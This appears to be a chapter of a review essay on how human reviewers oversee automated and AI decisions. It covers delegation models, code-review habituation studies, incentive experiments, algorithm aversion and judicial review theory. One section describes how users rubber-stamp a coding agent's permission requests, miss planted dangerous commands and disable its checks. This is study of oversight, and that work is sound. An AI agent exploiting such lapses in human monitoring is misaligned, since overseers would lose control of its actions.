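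In Huang and colleagues' example, a caseworker is 75 percent accurate working by hand (pW = 0.75) and 65 percent accurate signing everything the software produces (pA = 0.65). A caseworker who delegates and checks has to catch about 38 percent of the software's errors to do as well as working by hand.

The caseworker also cares about the work involved. In the example, a correct decision is worth 14 units more than a wrong one to the caseworker and 26 units more to the institution, which bears 30 percent of the burden of the caseworker's effort. For a caseworker so poor at checking that it is never worthwhile, working by hand raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.10, which is worth 1.4 units. This caseworker does every claim by hand if the effort of each decision is equivalent to 1.3 units, but signs every claim if it is equivalent to 1.5, which lowers accuracy from 75 to 65 percent.

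The caseworker switches abruptly between handing over no claims and handing over all of them because each claim handed over changes their payoff by the same amount. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises more and more steeply with the share delegated, the change becomes gradual. The overall change would probably also be gradual in an office whose caseworkers differ in speed and skill, even if each caseworker switched abruptly.

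A small gain in checking skill can cause a similar jump and make decisions slightly worse. Suppose deciding a claim by hand takes a caseworker 1 unit of effort. When their checking skill rises from 0.35 to 0.36 on the example's scale, they switch from deciding every claim by hand to delegating every claim and checking at about three-quarters of full intensity. They then catch about 35 percent of the software's errors, slightly too few to match their accuracy by hand, so accuracy falls from 75 to about 74 percent.

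Better software can leave the institution worse off. Suppose a decision by hand still costs 1 unit, but the caseworker is a poor checker. When the software is 65 percent accurate, signing saves 1 unit and loses 1.4 in expected success, so the caseworker works by hand. If an upgrade raises the software's accuracy to 70 percent, signing loses only 0.7, and the caseworker signs everything. Accuracy then falls from the 75 percent achieved by hand to 70 percent, and the value to the institution falls from 7.2 units to 6.2. For this caseworker, the harm occurs only when the software's accuracy is between about 68 and 74 percent. Below that range the caseworker still works by hand, and above it the institution gains from the switch to signing.

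Among people who already delegate, checking declines more gradually as the software improves, because the value of a check is proportional to 1 − pA. Less checking need not make decisions worse. Suppose a caseworker has a skill of 0.2 and deciding a claim by hand takes 2 units of effort. When the software is 65 percent accurate, the caseworker catches about 8 percent of its errors, which raises final accuracy to 67 percent. When the software is 71 percent accurate, the caseworker stops checking and final accuracy is 71 percent. Claimants are better off despite the lack of checking, at least until a kind of claim comes in that the software handles badly.

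Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician reading medical images. Working alone, the clinician matched expert diagnoses on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5 percent, taking about a third less time than without it. This fits the trade of accuracy for time that the model describes, but with 38 cases the percentages represent 17, 14 and 15 successes, too few to establish anything.

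### Programmers who approve more and comment less

Stronger evidence about habits comes from programmers, whose reviews often leave a public record. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. The 11,429 reviews were made on the code-sharing site GitHub over about seven months, mostly in the first half of 2025.

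The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. It rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell by 28 percent. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and the rest did not change.

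Yu and colleagues then examined whether the reviewers had formed a habit or had learned that the agents deserved more trust. They reasoned that someone who had only gained trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate barely changed commented about as much as before. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation fits the data better, though they can't rule out justified trust.

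I don't find this test convincing. Reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even from someone who read every line. Rational neglect also predicts less inspection, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the code finds fewer errors with each check and so has good reason to read less.

Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is evidence against the idea that approval rose only because the agents improved. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the data can't fully separate the two effects. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality.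 It shows that reviewers approve more and write less as they gain experience with agents, but it doesn't show whether they miss more problems.

The early figures are also evidence against the simplest form of automation bias, in which reviewers accept code because a machine wrote it. In January, before reviewers became more approving, they approved agents' code less often than people's code, 30.7 percent compared with 37.8 percent.

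### Clicking "approve" on an agent's requests

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for instance before running a command that could delete files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

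Anthropic published these figures to support a product change. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than a programmer at work, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. Unlike the code review study, this experiment had a known right answer, so justified deference can't explain the approvals. But the experiment can't separate neglect from automation bias. After 50 harmless requests, a tester could have reasonably expected the next one to be harmless, or could have grown tired and stopped reading.

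Another figure from Anthropic suggests that users are choosing where to spend their attention. They reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. If people accepted output just because a machine produced it, they should accept plans as readily as commands. A bad plan can waste an afternoon, and the user often knows better than the agent what they wanted, so reading a plan is more rewarding than reading the fiftieth command. (Some of these rejections will be changes of mind and not errors caught.)

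Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the permission system or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default reviewer for new sessions on several of its plans. Manual approval returns if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to respond similarly, by no longer paying for human vigilance and relying on machines instead.

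Some users who stop approving each step of an agent's work seem to oversee it instead by watching and stepping in. The Decoder reported in 2026 on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions and highly experienced users in over 40 percent. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to 9 percent.

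### Paying reviewers to think

If people neglect checking because it doesn't pay, then changing the pay should change their behaviour. *When Thinking Pays Off* tests this in an experiment, and its model of rational acceptance shows how strong the pull towards accepting can be. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem alone takes effort worth λ. A person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least their own chance minus

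λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a person would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of working out an answer, earns 6 pence for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. They should then accept an AI's answer even if the AI is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are.

In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion and confidence level on screen. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

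| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus where AI confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

A bonus of a few pence reduced acceptance of the AI's suggestions by well over half, which is hard to explain if people have a fixed tendency to believe machines. Even without a bonus, people accepted 73 percent of suggestions on images where the AI tended to do better than humans, but only 22 percent where it tended to do worse.

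Some of the new independence was fake, because people offered a bonus on every image often chose to solve the image themselves and then submitted the AI's answer anyway. They did this 38 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the group without a bonus. An employer who pays for checking can therefore get only the appearance of it. One advantage of planted errors is that reviewers are rewarded only for a correct answer.

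The overall differences in accuracy were small, at about one point. The paper reports them as statistically significant, but 60 people answering about 25 questions each could easily produce gaps that size by chance. The targeted bonus had a larger effect on images where humans tended to beat the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 percent. People in that group also worked more slowly. Multiplying the averages suggests that they got about 15 images right in the five minutes, compared with about 16 in the group with no bonus. Whether more careful review is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with a delay.

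### Losing the ability to check

Incentives can only bring back checking if reviewers still know how to do it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a simple model of how they might forget. People gain skill by working on cases the AI gets wrong, at a rate *L*, and lose skill on cases they leave to it, at a rate *F*. To keep their skill constant, they must work through a share of all cases equal to

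*F*/(*Lq* + *F*),

where *q* is again the AI's error rate. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they have to work through half of all cases when the AI errs 10 percent of the time, 91 percent when it errs 1 percent of the time, and 99 percent when it errs 0.1 percent of the time. For radiology, the model's estimate is more than nine cases in ten.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper also considers the case where people learn something from checking correct answers. The required share still rises as the AI improves, unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure, but the rise can be small. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much, the required share in the example goes from about 15 percent at a 10 percent error rate to about 17 percent at a 1 percent error rate.

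Lange argues that defeasible deference protects expertise because users must stay alert for exceptions. That seems too optimistic if exceptions are very rare and watching for them teaches little. An official who skips useful checks early on may, after some years, be unable to improve on the software's decisions. Deference would then be justified, but only because of the earlier neglect. Planted errors might slow this decline by giving officials regular failures to diagnose.

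## Reviewers who reject by default

An official who overturns nearly everything the software proposes may be a skeptical reviewer, who would do so however much effort the agency made. But some officials with the same record would accept better work, or the same work from a person. The agency needs to know which kind of official it is dealing with, because extra effort can persuade only some of them.

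### Four reasons for the same ruling

Suppose the benefits software proposes refusing a claim from a cannery worker who says her season ended early. The log shows that the software matched her claim against the employer's wage records. Four officials might each overturn the refusal for a different reason:

- A blanket rejecter thinks the agency's standard of eligibility is so wrong that no amount of checking could make its proposals acceptable, and doesn't open the log.
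- A demanding official wants a telephone call to the employer as well as the match, and the log shows no call.
- An algorithm-averse official saw the software misread a date last month. The same proposal from a colleague, with the same log, would have gone through.
- An overconfident official reads the worker's letter and feels 90 percent sure that she qualifies. On letters like this one, the official's confident impressions are right only 70 percent of the time.

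The demanding official would have ruled differently after a telephone call, and the algorithm-averse official would have done so if the author had been human. The overconfident official might have ruled differently after seeing their own error rate. None of this would have changed the ruling of the blanket rejecter, the only one of the four who fits the strict definition of a skeptical reviewer.

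A high burden of proof is a form of conditional review with a high threshold. It works only if the reviewer would actually reject proposals that fall short and whoever runs the system can afford to meet the burden. In the earlier example, the official could not credibly insist on the call, because matched proposals were wrong 5 percent of the time and caseworkers deciding by hand were wrong 10 percent of the time. If caseworkers were wrong only 4 percent of the time, the official would do best to overturn a matched proposal without a call and uphold one with a call, since proposals with both are wrong 2 percent of the time. The agency would then pay $10 for the match and the call to avoid a $20 reversal.

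If the official also required a $15 visit to the employer, the total would come to $25 and the agency would do none of the required work. If meeting a burden of proof costs the system more than a reversal, the burden has the same effect on effort as blanket rejection, even if the official would uphold a proposal that met it.

### Does blanket rejection destroy effort?

In Turner's model, a system facing a skeptical reviewer makes no effort. The argument has four premises:

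1. Effort costs the system something.
2. Effort benefits the system only if its decision takes effect.
3. The reviewer overturns every proposal, however good.
4. The system goes on making proposals.

If all four hold, the reviewer receives a stream of careless proposals. The first premise is hard to dispute, but the others can fail.

The second fails if the system values good work for its own sake. In the worked example, high effort cost 1 and removed 0.6 of error variance. Suppose careful work is worth *v* to the system whatever the ruling, perhaps because its engineers take pride in it. If *v* is at least 0.4 but less than 1, the system works hard for a deferential reviewer but not for a blanket rejecter. If *v* is at least 1, it works hard for both. A vendor with twenty other customers may have a large *v*, since the same testing improves what it sells to them. The effort can also be useful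 after a reversal if the caseworker who takes over the claim uses the software's wage match.

The third premise fails if rejection is uncertain, but an official who overturns nine proposals in ten at random still gives the agency no reason to spend $4 on a match. Even an official who overturns most good work can motivate the agency to make an effort, as long as effort raises the chance of approval. Suppose the official overturns 95 percent of unmatched claims and 70 percent of matched ones. Matching then lowers the expected cost of reversals from $19 to $14 per claim, which saves the agency more than the $4 it spends.

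US courts offer some evidence of this. The Mercatus Center's *Ensuring Limited but Consistent Judicial Review of Agency Regulatory Analysis* reports that agencies tend to improve their analysis after losing in court. Its main example is the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose economic analysis measurably improved after 2012, once the agency had lost several prominent cases. It also finds that courts are highly inconsistent in how thoroughly they examine such analysis. The commission apparently responded because better analysis could reduce its risk of losing, whereas better work makes no difference to a reviewer who rejects everything.

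The fourth premise fails if the agency switches the software off and sends every claim straight to the queue. A blanket rejecter loses nothing from this change, because those claims would have gone to the queue anyway.

A reviewer who is difficult but doesn't reject everything can give the agency a reason to check claims before proposing. Suppose half of all claims are strong. A proposal on a strong claim succeeds and saves the agency $30, while the reviewer spots and overturns every proposal on a weak claim, which costs the agency $10. Proposing on every claim earns the agency an average of $10 per claim. Checking first and proposing only on strong claims earns an average of $15 minus the cost of the check, so the agency would pay up to $5 per check.

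Now suppose the official demands paperwork with every proposal. If the paperwork costs $10, proposing without checking earns nothing, and a check is worth up to $10. At $20, the agency would propose nothing without checking first, and a check is worth only $5 again. At $30, even strong claims bring no gain, and the agency stops making proposals. Raising the cost of proposals therefore encourages care only up to a point, beyond which the agency no longer proposes anything.

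### When reversal rescues the system

Conditional review can also reduce effort in Turner's 2017 model, which treats effort as an agency's investment in its capacity to carry out its policies precisely. Court review sometimes does not affect this investment, but it can weaken the incentive to invest even if the agency does not want to subvert the policy.

Whether review strengthens or weakens the incentive to take care depends on how much the agency loses from a reversal. Suppose the agency loses 2.0 from errors if its software is careless, and 0.5 from errors plus 1 from effort if it is careful. Without a reviewer, the agency takes care, because 1.5 is less than 2.0. Now suppose an official overturns careless work, and the caseworkers who take over make few mistakes, so the agency loses only 1.2 from a reversal. The agency then stops taking care, because the reversal reduces its loss from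 carelessness to less than the 1.5 it would lose by being careful.

If the official also counts the caseworkers' errors as a loss of 1.2, the official would have been better off promising to approve everything, which would have produced careful software and a loss of 0.5. But the promise isn't credible, because an official who received careless work would want to overturn it. A penalty of more than 0.3 for each reversal would solve the problem, because careless work would then bring a larger loss than careful work. In Turner's later model, which produced the three types of reviewer, a reversal can't rescue the system from its careless work, because it leaves errors just as large and adds a penalty.

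In *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, Fox and Stephenson (2011) model elected leaders who enact bold but ill-advised policies to impress voters. Courts can make this worse by sparing leaders the consequences of those policies, but they can also discourage it by alerting voters to unjustified action. A benefits office could get some of this deterrent effect by publishing how often its officials overturn the software.

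### When opposing biases help

Turner showed in 2019 that a third party can gain when the agent's bias is opposite to the overseer's. The earlier caseload of hardship supplements can illustrate this result. Suppose the legislature wants every claimant to get exactly the amount their case warrants, and the official thinks awards should be $100 lower. The legislature chooses who runs the agency.

| Agency's aim | Official's rule | Effort | Legislature's loss |
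|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the case calls for | uphold everything | low | 0.90 |
| $20 too generous | uphold only careful work | high | 0.34 |
| $40 too generous | overturn everything | low | 3.00 |

An agency that shares the legislature's aims has views close enough to the official's to get approval without effort. A slightly generous agency disagrees with the official enough to make the threat of reversal credible, so it has to do careful work to win approval. The generosity makes the legislature worse off by 0.04, but the careful work reduces error variance by 0.6. An agency biased towards the official's side would face no credible threat of reversal.

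In the last row, another $20 of bias is enough to make the official reject everything, which leaves the legislature far worse off than with an unbiased agency. A legislature that doesn't know the official's views precisely would be taking a serious risk by appointing a biased agency on purpose.

### How people came to be seen as averse to algorithms

In these models, the reviewer rejects because of a disagreement about outcomes. Psychologists have studied people who share the machine's goal and know its record but still reject it.

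*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments. In the basic version, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real past applicants had done. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 applicants alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

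People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, but it made visible mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In one of the studies, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so overconfidence in one's own judgment can't explain the whole effect.

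Participants chose one forecaster for all ten cases before seeing any of them. This is closer to adopting a blanket rule than to reviewing individual proposals, and the experiments don't show how they would have treated each prediction as it arrived.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2016 follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Nevada's referees have that option, unlike officials who can only uphold or overturn a decision.

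In contrast to findings of aversion, *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes work by Logg and colleagues in which people followed identical advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a person. The paper adds that aversion is often stronger among experts, which matters for review because agencies tend to appoint reviewers for their expertise.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis meant to reconcile the two sets of findings. MIT Sloan says it covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and thought the task did not call for a personal approach. Otherwise, they preferred a human. An official may therefore accept software that matches wage records but reject equally accurate software that assesses hardship. More testing would do little to change that official's mind,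 because the objection isn't about accuracy.

Researchers have also begun to study how people combine a machine's advice with their own knowledge. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people with private information weigh AI advice naively.

### An experiment with fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues measured this weighing. In July 2024 they asked 1,501 people in the United States, recruited online, to each judge whether 30 statements were true or false. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and about 65 percent were true. Participants saw a link to a Google search beside each statement, along with an estimate by OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated the estimates so that, for example, about 80 percent of the statements rated 80 percent likely to be true were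 true, and they tested whether participants understood this. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, had a better chance of winning another $20 if they were more accurate, and saw the right answer after every statement.

In September, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The arrangements differed in how much of the AI's estimate people saw and in whether the AI decided the cases it was confident about.

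In July people were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3 percent). They did better than the AI when its estimate was uncertain. When it estimated a probability of 50 percent, they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had copied it. But when the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to copy it.

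The shortfall on those confident cases was fairly small. In one of the September arrangements, people who saw an estimate of 24 percent were right about 73 percent of the time, and would have been right 76 percent of the time if they had followed the AI. At an estimate of 81 percent, they were right 78 percent of the time instead of 81. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that mistakes in combining the evidence caused at least 7.7 percent of people's errors. Letting the AI decide the confident cases alone raised accuracy from 72.3 to 74.9 percent. Also showing people its estimates on the remaining cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

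People might underuse advice because they think too little of the AI or too much of themselves. To separate these causes, Agarwal and colleagues used the arrangement without AI estimates to learn how reliable people's own judgments were. A simple version of their analysis uses the formula

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* log(*x*/(1 − *x*)) + *c* log(*s*/(1 − *s*)).

Here *x* is the AI's probability, *s* is the probability based on the person's own evidence, and *p* is the person's final probability. If the two sources are independent, and true and false statements are equally common, the correct weights are *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. The table also includes radiologists from an earlier study. It applies each pair of weights to an example in which an official's own reading suggests a 70 percent chance that a claimant qualifies and the software's estimate is 20 percent.

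| | Weight on the AI (*b*) | Weight on own evidence (*c*) | Official's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 56% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 59% |

With the correct weights, the official would accept the software's refusal. With either of the other pairs of weights, the official would overrule it, through overconfidence in one case and neglect of the AI in the other.

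Overconfidence caused most of the fact-checkers' lost accuracy. Combining the evidence perfectly would have raised their accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting neglect of the AI by 0.1. Statements that participants reported as definitely false were true 29 percent of the time.

The researchers did not preregister this breakdown, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. The result also differs from the one for radiologists, which limits how far it generalizes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If benefits officials resemble the radiologists, showing them their own error rates would achieve little, and showing them evidence of the software's accuracy would achieve more.

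### Checking less and still overruling

The same fact-checkers who gave the AI too little weight also worked less when it was confident. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100 percent chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50 percent chance. On statements the AI rated above 75 percent, people who saw the estimate spent 7 seconds less than people who did not, and their use of outside sources was 11 percentage points lower. On statements it rated between 25 and 75 percent, seeing the estimate cut time by 1 second and the use of outside sources by 3 points.

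These two habits are compatible because a reviewer decides how hard to look before deciding how much to trust what they find. An official who sees that the software is 90 percent sure a claimant doesn't qualify has good reason to expect little from a long search, so they skim the file, but then they trust their impression as if they had searched thoroughly. With the fact-checkers' weights, the official overrules the software once that impression puts the claimant's chances of qualifying above 75 percent, rather than the 90 percent that the correct weights require. In the experiment, overconfidence was especially strong among people who reported using no outside source.

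The lost effort did little harm. It made people's own judgments about 2.7 percentage points less likely to be right on statements the AI rated below 25 percent, and its effect across all statements was close to zero. Asking reviewers to spend longer on each file would therefore have fixed only a small part of the problem.

How reviewers weigh advice also affects how much a developer gains from building a better system. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming people responded to its estimates as they had in 2024. Working alone with web search, the newer model is right on 86.4 percent of the statements, 13.1 points more than GPT-4o. If people see its estimates and make the final decision, predicted accuracy is 83.0 percent, only 8.9 points more than with GPT-4o. A developer paid for the accuracy of the final decisions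 would therefore be paid for about two-thirds of the model's improvement.

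## Reviewers who approve only after visible effort

American courts have reviewed government agencies conditionally since about 1970. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they apply this standard by examining how the agency reached its decision. In "hard look" review, a court reads the agency's written record and checks that the agency examined the relevant evidence and explained how the facts led to its choice. Courts don't decide every regulation on its merits because few judges know enough toxicology or economics. They also don't limit review to rules that no reasonable person would adopt, because they would then reject almost none.

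Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, describes how demanding hard look review can be. In 1981 a federal appeals court upheld pollution limits for coal-fired power plants in a 110-page opinion, with about 45 pages on the agency's evidence and arguments. In 1992 another court struck down exposure limits for 428 workplace contaminants because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not explained the risk from each one. The judges accepted that OSHA lacked the resources to analyse all 428 in detail, but held that the law required it to do so. Courts still uphold most major rules.

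Defenders of hard look review say it makes agencies think before they act. Critics reply that agency lawyers can write an impressive record for almost any decision, often after the real choice has been made elsewhere, and that judges can't tell good science from bad. The critic Martin Shapiro wrote, "Courts cannot take a hard look at materials they cannot understand." Critics also say the records are very expensive.

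### What a court can learn from a record it doesn't understand

Stephenson, a Harvard law professor, accepts nearly all of this criticism for the sake of argument but still thinks the record is useful. Because a good record takes a lot of effort to produce, an agency will produce one only if it expects a lot from the rule. The effort therefore gives the court some evidence of how much the agency values the rule, even if the judges can't understand the analysis. Economists explain some advertising the same way, since a firm that spends heavily to win first-time customers must expect them to come back.

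In Stephenson's example, a proposed OSHA rule would save between 0 and 20 lives a year. OSHA knows the number, but to the court every number in that range is equally likely. OSHA thinks the rule is worthwhile if it saves at least 6 lives, while the court thinks it must save at least 12. The court's best guess is 10, so it would reject the rule if it were deciding alone. But OSHA would not have proposed a rule that saved fewer than 6. The proposal therefore raises the court's estimate to 13, the midpoint between 6 and 20, and the court upholds the rule without needing a record.

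Now suppose the court's standard is 15 lives. A bare proposal is no longer enough. But if a thorough record costs OSHA as much as saving 4 lives is worth to it, OSHA will produce one only for a rule that saves at least 10. The midpoint between 10 and 20 is 15, so the court can uphold a rule that arrives with such a record. For any standard *j* from 13 to 20, the record has to cost OSHA the equivalent of

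2*j* − 26

lives. The court still makes mistakes, because it upholds rules that save 11 or 12 lives, which it would reject if it knew. But without the record it would have rejected every rule, including those that save 19.

The signal is credible only under certain conditions. The record has to be a real burden on the agency, and the court has to know roughly how large a burden. If new software cut the cost from 4 to 1, a thorough record would show only that the rule saves at least 7 lives. The court's estimate would be 13.5, and it should go back to rejecting. (Justifications written by AI raise this problem in an acute form.)

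The agency and the court also have to want broadly similar things, so that a rule the agency values more is likely to be one the court also considers better. This condition could easily fail in a benefits office. If the agency keeps the money it saves by refusing claims, it may put the most effort into defending the refusals that save it the most. An official who took a thick file as a sign that the refusal was right would then be making a serious mistake.

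In Turner's model, a conditional reviewer rewards effort because effort improves the decision. In the simplest version of Stephenson's theory, the effort of compiling a record does not improve the rule and only gives the court information. An agency may therefore be right that the paperwork does nothing to improve its rule, even though the court is right to demand it.

### Effort the reviewer can't see

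Most agency work does some good, and a court sees only part of it. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson model this with a reviewer who can only uphold a rule or leave the default in place. The agency decides whether to propose a rule and how much visible and hidden effort to put into it, and it alone bears the burden of that effort.

Let *a* be visible effort and *b* hidden effort. In the benefits office, *a* might be documented tests and *b* the hours that engineers spend working out why an odd case failed. Suppose that

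quality = 2√*a* + 2√*b*, and cost = *a* + *b*.

With no reviewer, the agency adds each kind of effort until another unit would improve quality by less than it costs. It stops at *a* = *b* = 1, where quality is 4, the cost is 2, and the agency is left with 2.

Now add a reviewer who values the default at 5 and will therefore veto anything worse. The reviewer can't see *b* but can work it out. Hidden effort has no effect on the ruling, so the agency will do only as much of it as it would choose for its own reasons, which is still 1. The reviewer therefore upholds the rule if

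2√*a* + 2 ≥ 5,

or *a* ≥ 2.25. The agency supplies exactly that. It pays 3.25 for a quality of 5 and is left with 1.75.

The agency puts too much of its effort into work the reviewer can see. It could reach the same quality of 5 with 1.5625 of each kind of effort, for a total of 3.125 instead of the current 3.25. If it split the 3.25 equally, quality would rise to 5.1, which both the agency and the reviewer would prefer. But the agency can't prove that it has done the hidden half, and once the reviewer had approved a lower level of visible effort, the agency would cut hidden effort back to 1.

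The waste is small here because each unit of effort costs the same. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson assume that effort becomes more expensive as the agency does more of it, for instance because its best staff are already busy. Suppose the cost is (*a* + *b*)²/4. An unreviewed agency would again choose *a* = *b* = 1. But each extra unit of visible effort makes hidden effort more expensive, so the agency cuts hidden effort, and the reviewer has to demand still more visible effort to make up for it. To reach a quality of 5, visible effort must rise to about 4.2, while hidden effort falls to about 0.2. This costs about 4.8, compared with 2.4 if the agency reached the same quality by splitting its effort equally.

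This pattern still holds if the two kinds of effort partly replace or partly reinforce each other, but it may not hold if they reinforce each other strongly. For example, if documented tests made the engineers' hours of investigation far more productive, a demand for more tests could also lead them to investigate more.

### Useful proposals that nobody makes

The distortion can also stop an agency from proposing anything. Under the first cost formula, if the default is worth 1.8 to the agency, it makes no proposal, because meeting the reviewer's standard would leave it with only 1.75. Yet both would be better off with a proposal that used 1.625 of each kind of effort. The reviewer would get a quality of 5.1 instead of the default's 5, and the agency would get 1.85 instead of 1.8.

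The agency stops making such proposals whenever the default is worth between 1.75 and 1.875 to it. With the second cost formula, the range is about 0.2 to 2.6. Removing the reviewer would not bring these proposals back, because the agency would then propose a rule of quality 4, which the reviewer likes less than the default.

In this model, reviewers also gain less than they might expect. Suppose the default is worth 1 to the agency. If the reviewer insisted on a quality of 6, the agency would supply 4 units of visible effort and be no worse off than under the default. But the reviewer can't credibly insist on that, just as the official in the benefits office couldn't credibly insist on a telephone call. Once the agency has supplied 2.25, the reviewer has no reason to veto. The resulting rule is exactly as good for the reviewer as having no rule. Graded effort produced the same result for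 the official in Turner's model.

Voters can be in a stronger position when the challenger is as good as the incumbent. They lose nothing by replacing the incumbent, so they can credibly demand more effort. By the same logic, a benefits agency with two equally good vendors could credibly insist on more testing than an agency tied to one.

### Why hiding the work doesn't help

In this model, an agency that dislikes effort has no reason to hide it from its reviewer. If all its effort were visible, the reviewer would approve 1.5625 of each kind, and the agency would be left with 1.875 instead of 1.75. The reviewer could not use the extra information to ask for more, because it would still have to accept anything at least as good as the default.

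Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that forcing agencies to disclose their work is the wrong reform. When work stays hidden, it is probably because showing it is too burdensome or the reviewer wouldn't understand it. Easier ways to demonstrate effort and reviewers with more expertise would therefore achieve more. How much more depends on how burdensome effort is. The agency would give up at most 0.125 to make its hidden work visible in the first version of the example, and up to about 2.4 in the second.

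This result is about effort, but agencies also have other information to hide. For example, an agency that has tuned its software to refuse doubtful claims may willingly show how thoroughly it tested the software but be much more reluctant to reveal what it was testing for.

### When a tougher reviewer helps the public

A tougher reviewer, one who values the default more, gets better rules until the agency gives up. Whether the public benefits depends on what the original problem was.

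If the problem is slack, the public values the default as the agency does, and it loses nothing from the agency's effort because the staff would otherwise have been idle. If the problem is drift, the public values the default as the reviewer does, and the effort takes staff away from other useful work. The table uses the first cost formula, assumes that the default is worth 1 to the agency, and shows gains relative to the default.

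| Quality the reviewer requires | Visible effort | Public's gain, slack | Public's gain, drift | Public's gain, drift, without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 4 | −3.25 | −3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | −5 | −4 |
| 7 | no proposal | 0 | 0 | −5 |

When slack is the problem, the public gains 3 without review and 5 with a tougher reviewer. The public would do best to appoint a reviewer who is more hostile to new rules than it is. But if the reviewer is one step tougher still, the agency stops proposing rules and the public gains nothing.

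Where drift is the problem, the tougher reviewer makes the public worse off until the agency stops proposing rules. The agency puts in just enough effort to make its rule as good as the default, so the public bears the burden of that effort and gains nothing. A public-spirited reviewer would do no better, because the agency has already spent the effort by the time of the ruling and a veto can't recover it. In this case the public would always do at least as well by abolishing either the review or the rules.

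That is a severe conclusion, and it depends on a clean separation between skimping on testing and leaning towards refusal. Few real agencies would show that separation, since one office can have both problems. The model is still a reason to check whether staff time has a better use before making a reviewer stricter.

### Deference to audit

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a form of conditional review for the US government's own AI. Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", a court would ask whether the agency had tested and documented the system to a set standard and had someone independent verify this, rather than judge whether an AI-assisted decision was technically right. If the agency had done so, the court would presume that the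 technical side of the decision was reasonable. The court would be more skeptical if the agency had skipped this work.

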